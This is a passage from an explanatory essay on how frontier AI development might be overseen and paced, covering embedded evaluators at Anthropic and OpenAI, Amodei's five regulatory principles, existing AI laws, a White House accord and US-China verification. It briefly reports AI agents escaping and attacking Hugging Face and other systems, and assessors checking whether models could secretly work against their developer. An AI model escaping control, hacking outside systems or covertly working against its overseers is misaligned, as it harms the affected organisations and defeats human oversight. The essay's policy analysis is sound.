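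An earlier METR project shows that this kind of access can produce findings that are awkward for the developer. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time, and the company's shares began trading two weeks later. But Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster too, which may well be true. Readers still have to trust METR for the result, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

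OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
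| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of these assessors is tasked with checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a large part of why Amodei wanted evaluators. They also cannot read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio reports that if Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who has seen a rule broken is unlikely to come forward on those terms, particularly as OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked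 on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

### What bank examiners have that evaluators lack

Amodei and Anthropic both cite bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks, which cannot choose or dismiss them. The examiners can demand any record, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers.

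Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can punish the banks. Without that, he expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He thinks that if they earn a fifth as much as the developer's employees they sit beside, they will eventually apply for jobs with the developer.

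METR's fundraising partly answers the question about money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic. The funding doesn't answer another critic's complaint, quoted by Karpf, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Bank supervision solves both problems because banks pay for it through fees, but the regulator sets the fees and hires the examiners. Congress could fund AI evaluators the same way.

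The number of evaluators also matters. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. More evaluators would see more, but each one given deep access would add to the risk of theft. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including one in which attackers stole a key to public models. It believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

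Even examiners with legal powers may fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, and had not made it fix them in time. AI evaluators can so far only publish their findings, which is useful if a customer, a court or a state attorney general acts on them.

### Amodei's five principles

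The word "pacing" comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies published in July 2026. The letter asked the government to back joint work between countries on methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which implied that nobody yet had the means to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, quotes the letter and suggests starting with regulation at home, since international agreement may take longer.

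Amodei took up the phrase in September, and his November essay proposes provisions for an American law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This summary draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What companies would have to do | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|
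| Risk assessment | Assess a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release; report serious incidents | Nothing directly |
| Testing and auditing | Let government agencies or licensed outsiders test for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security | Release, training or internal use, if the risk is unacceptable |
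| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Nothing directly |
| Waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to advance the next one | That use of the model, for longer if an agency extends the wait |
| Pacing | Improve safety and security as models pass set levels of capability | Training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up |

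Until this year, Amodei writes, Anthropic and many other safety advocates mostly asked for transparency laws and export controls, because it was hard to persuade policymakers to do more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June he wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The November version of the proposal extends that power to models that a company trains and uses but does not sell. This closes an important gap, because an unsold model can still attack another company's servers or help build its own successor.

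The essay gives no figures for the capability levels at which the last principle would apply. An agency would have to choose those levels, and much of the law's effect would depend on that choice.

The waiting period would also be difficult to enforce. A company could still use the new model for safety research during that time, and some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a better way to find a model's mistakes can also be used to train it. Only someone who could read the research and question the researchers would notice a company misusing the exemption, so enforcement would depend on the embedded evaluators. The company could also keep using its previous model to develop the next one. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic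 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The laws that already exist

The strongest existing law is the European Union's AI Act. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill, SB 315.

| Law | What officials receive or can see | What they can stop | Maximum fine |
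|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, reports of serious incidents, and the model itself if they decide to evaluate it | Sale of the model in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | No power to block a model | $1 million per violation |
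| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | No power to block a model | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A million dollars is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion. The American laws work mainly by making companies write down what they do, so that employees, journalists and courts can compare those accounts with the companies' conduct. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular reports on a company's overall risks and a duty to engage at least one independent evaluator.

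Developers can easily game written frameworks. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law and kept its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. He wants independent auditors to check the reports, and asks who would decide whether a report is good enough.

Europe could hurt a company far more by closing its market to a model, but that threat has little force if the company trains the model in Texas and uses it only for research there. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report incidents depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The Act defines one by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent's escape and break-in to a computer may therefore not have to be reported if it does little damage, even though regulators would learn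 a great deal from it. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and it has not said whether it told the EU about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

Trump signed an executive order in June that provides for a government review of powerful models before release. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review. After industry objected, the final order allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Amodei said at the time that the order should have made testing mandatory.

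### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. A signatory promises to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks both, and an independent committee of the board makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

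This resembles the way large companies check their accounts, but much less law governs it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. A company that chooses a lenient auditor or ignores a strict one breaks no new law, but it might break an existing one, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, as saying that it could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

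The accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its new assessments supported its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge of employee-like access. A weak common standard can give a company an easier commitment to meet than its own promise.

### What the United States and China could check

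After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which probably made the talks harder.

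A hotline could help without giving either side the right to inspect anything. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had ordered an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Washington would first have to know what had happened, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The other side would also have to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

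Amodei would start with narrow agreements and then move to broader ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, then tests of powerful models before release, and later perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

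Arms control has usually applied to weapons and tests that the other side could detect. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which the two sides could not reliably detect from a distance. The SALT agreements of the 1970s capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei models his speed limit on SALT, although satellites cannot measure a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions.

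| What an agreement might limit | How a rival could check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records, serial numbers and inspections | Smuggling and undeclared domestic production |
| Large data centres | Satellite images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Chips spread over many small sites |
| Large training runs | Inspectors or recording devices inside the data centre | A company disguises a run or divides it into smaller ones |
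| Use of AI for AI research | Evaluators with access to staff and internal records | A company mislabels the work or moves it elsewhere |

A government would find it hard to hide an attempt to train the world's best AI model, because the work needs so many chips and so much electricity. An H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand would fit in an ordinary industrial building and attract little attention, but they would take more than a year and a half to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

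A secret research programme that used an already trained model would be much harder to detect, because running copies of a model takes far less computing power than training it. Inspectors inside the data centre would help. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. But a model is much easier to smuggle out than a missile, because it fits on a few hard drives. Rival countries are also unlikely to let each other's inspectors near their best models, since the inspectors might steal them.

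The New Indian Express also describes a game-theory paper from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the paper's scenarios, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, telling Beijing about accidents could do more for an agreement than another round of export controls. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data. Still, a real follower without enough chips could not sprint far, however little it feared an accident.

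### Who should set the pace

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals would all benefit Anthropic by making its competitors adopt practices it already has. Karpf thinks no industry should design its own limits, whatever its leaders intend. The economist George Stigler similarly argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Anthropic's lobbying supports Karpf's suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that in October the company backed an industry draft of a federal bill that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophe. He says this is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and he expects the company to keep opposing strong ones. The November essay contradicts the draft on both points. Amodei now wants federal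 law to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

These positions would put some burden on Anthropic, and the waiting period would most burden whichever company had the strongest model. The proposals could also be good even though Anthropic has a stake in them. The larger danger is that the companies will help set the thresholds and choose the tests after the law has passed, when fewer people are paying attention.

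OpenAI proposes standards that the companies would agree among themselves, with no particular role for the government. This would not answer Karpf's objection. It could also break competition law, which normally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wants the government to permit such agreements. Elon Musk doubted that research would slow down but said that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would not restrict the models they use internally.

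Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but thinks they fall short. The leading companies already test their models, he says, so a law requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A law could meet part of this objection by requiring developers to show that a model is safe, as drug companies must for their drugs, so that an unclear result would count against release. Such a rule would have barred OpenAI from releasing Astra when it did, because outside testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

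A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Officials would still need a way to tell which systems the ban covered, and inspectors to look for them.

Others reject all of this because they think any American limit helps China. Trump has refused to slow down, and within days of Amodei's September essay he called fear of AI a "hoax". Mowshowitz replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Some checks, such as reporting an incident or admitting an evaluator, hardly delay a model, and better protection against theft would help keep American models out of Chinese hands. But waiting periods and the power to block training could shorten the lead, so the objection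 has some merit there. The Global Times made nearly the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on a Bulgarian news site, though Trump can still veto what they pass. Amodei has promised that a law based on his principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests an easy way to test that promise, which is to write the strong federal bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
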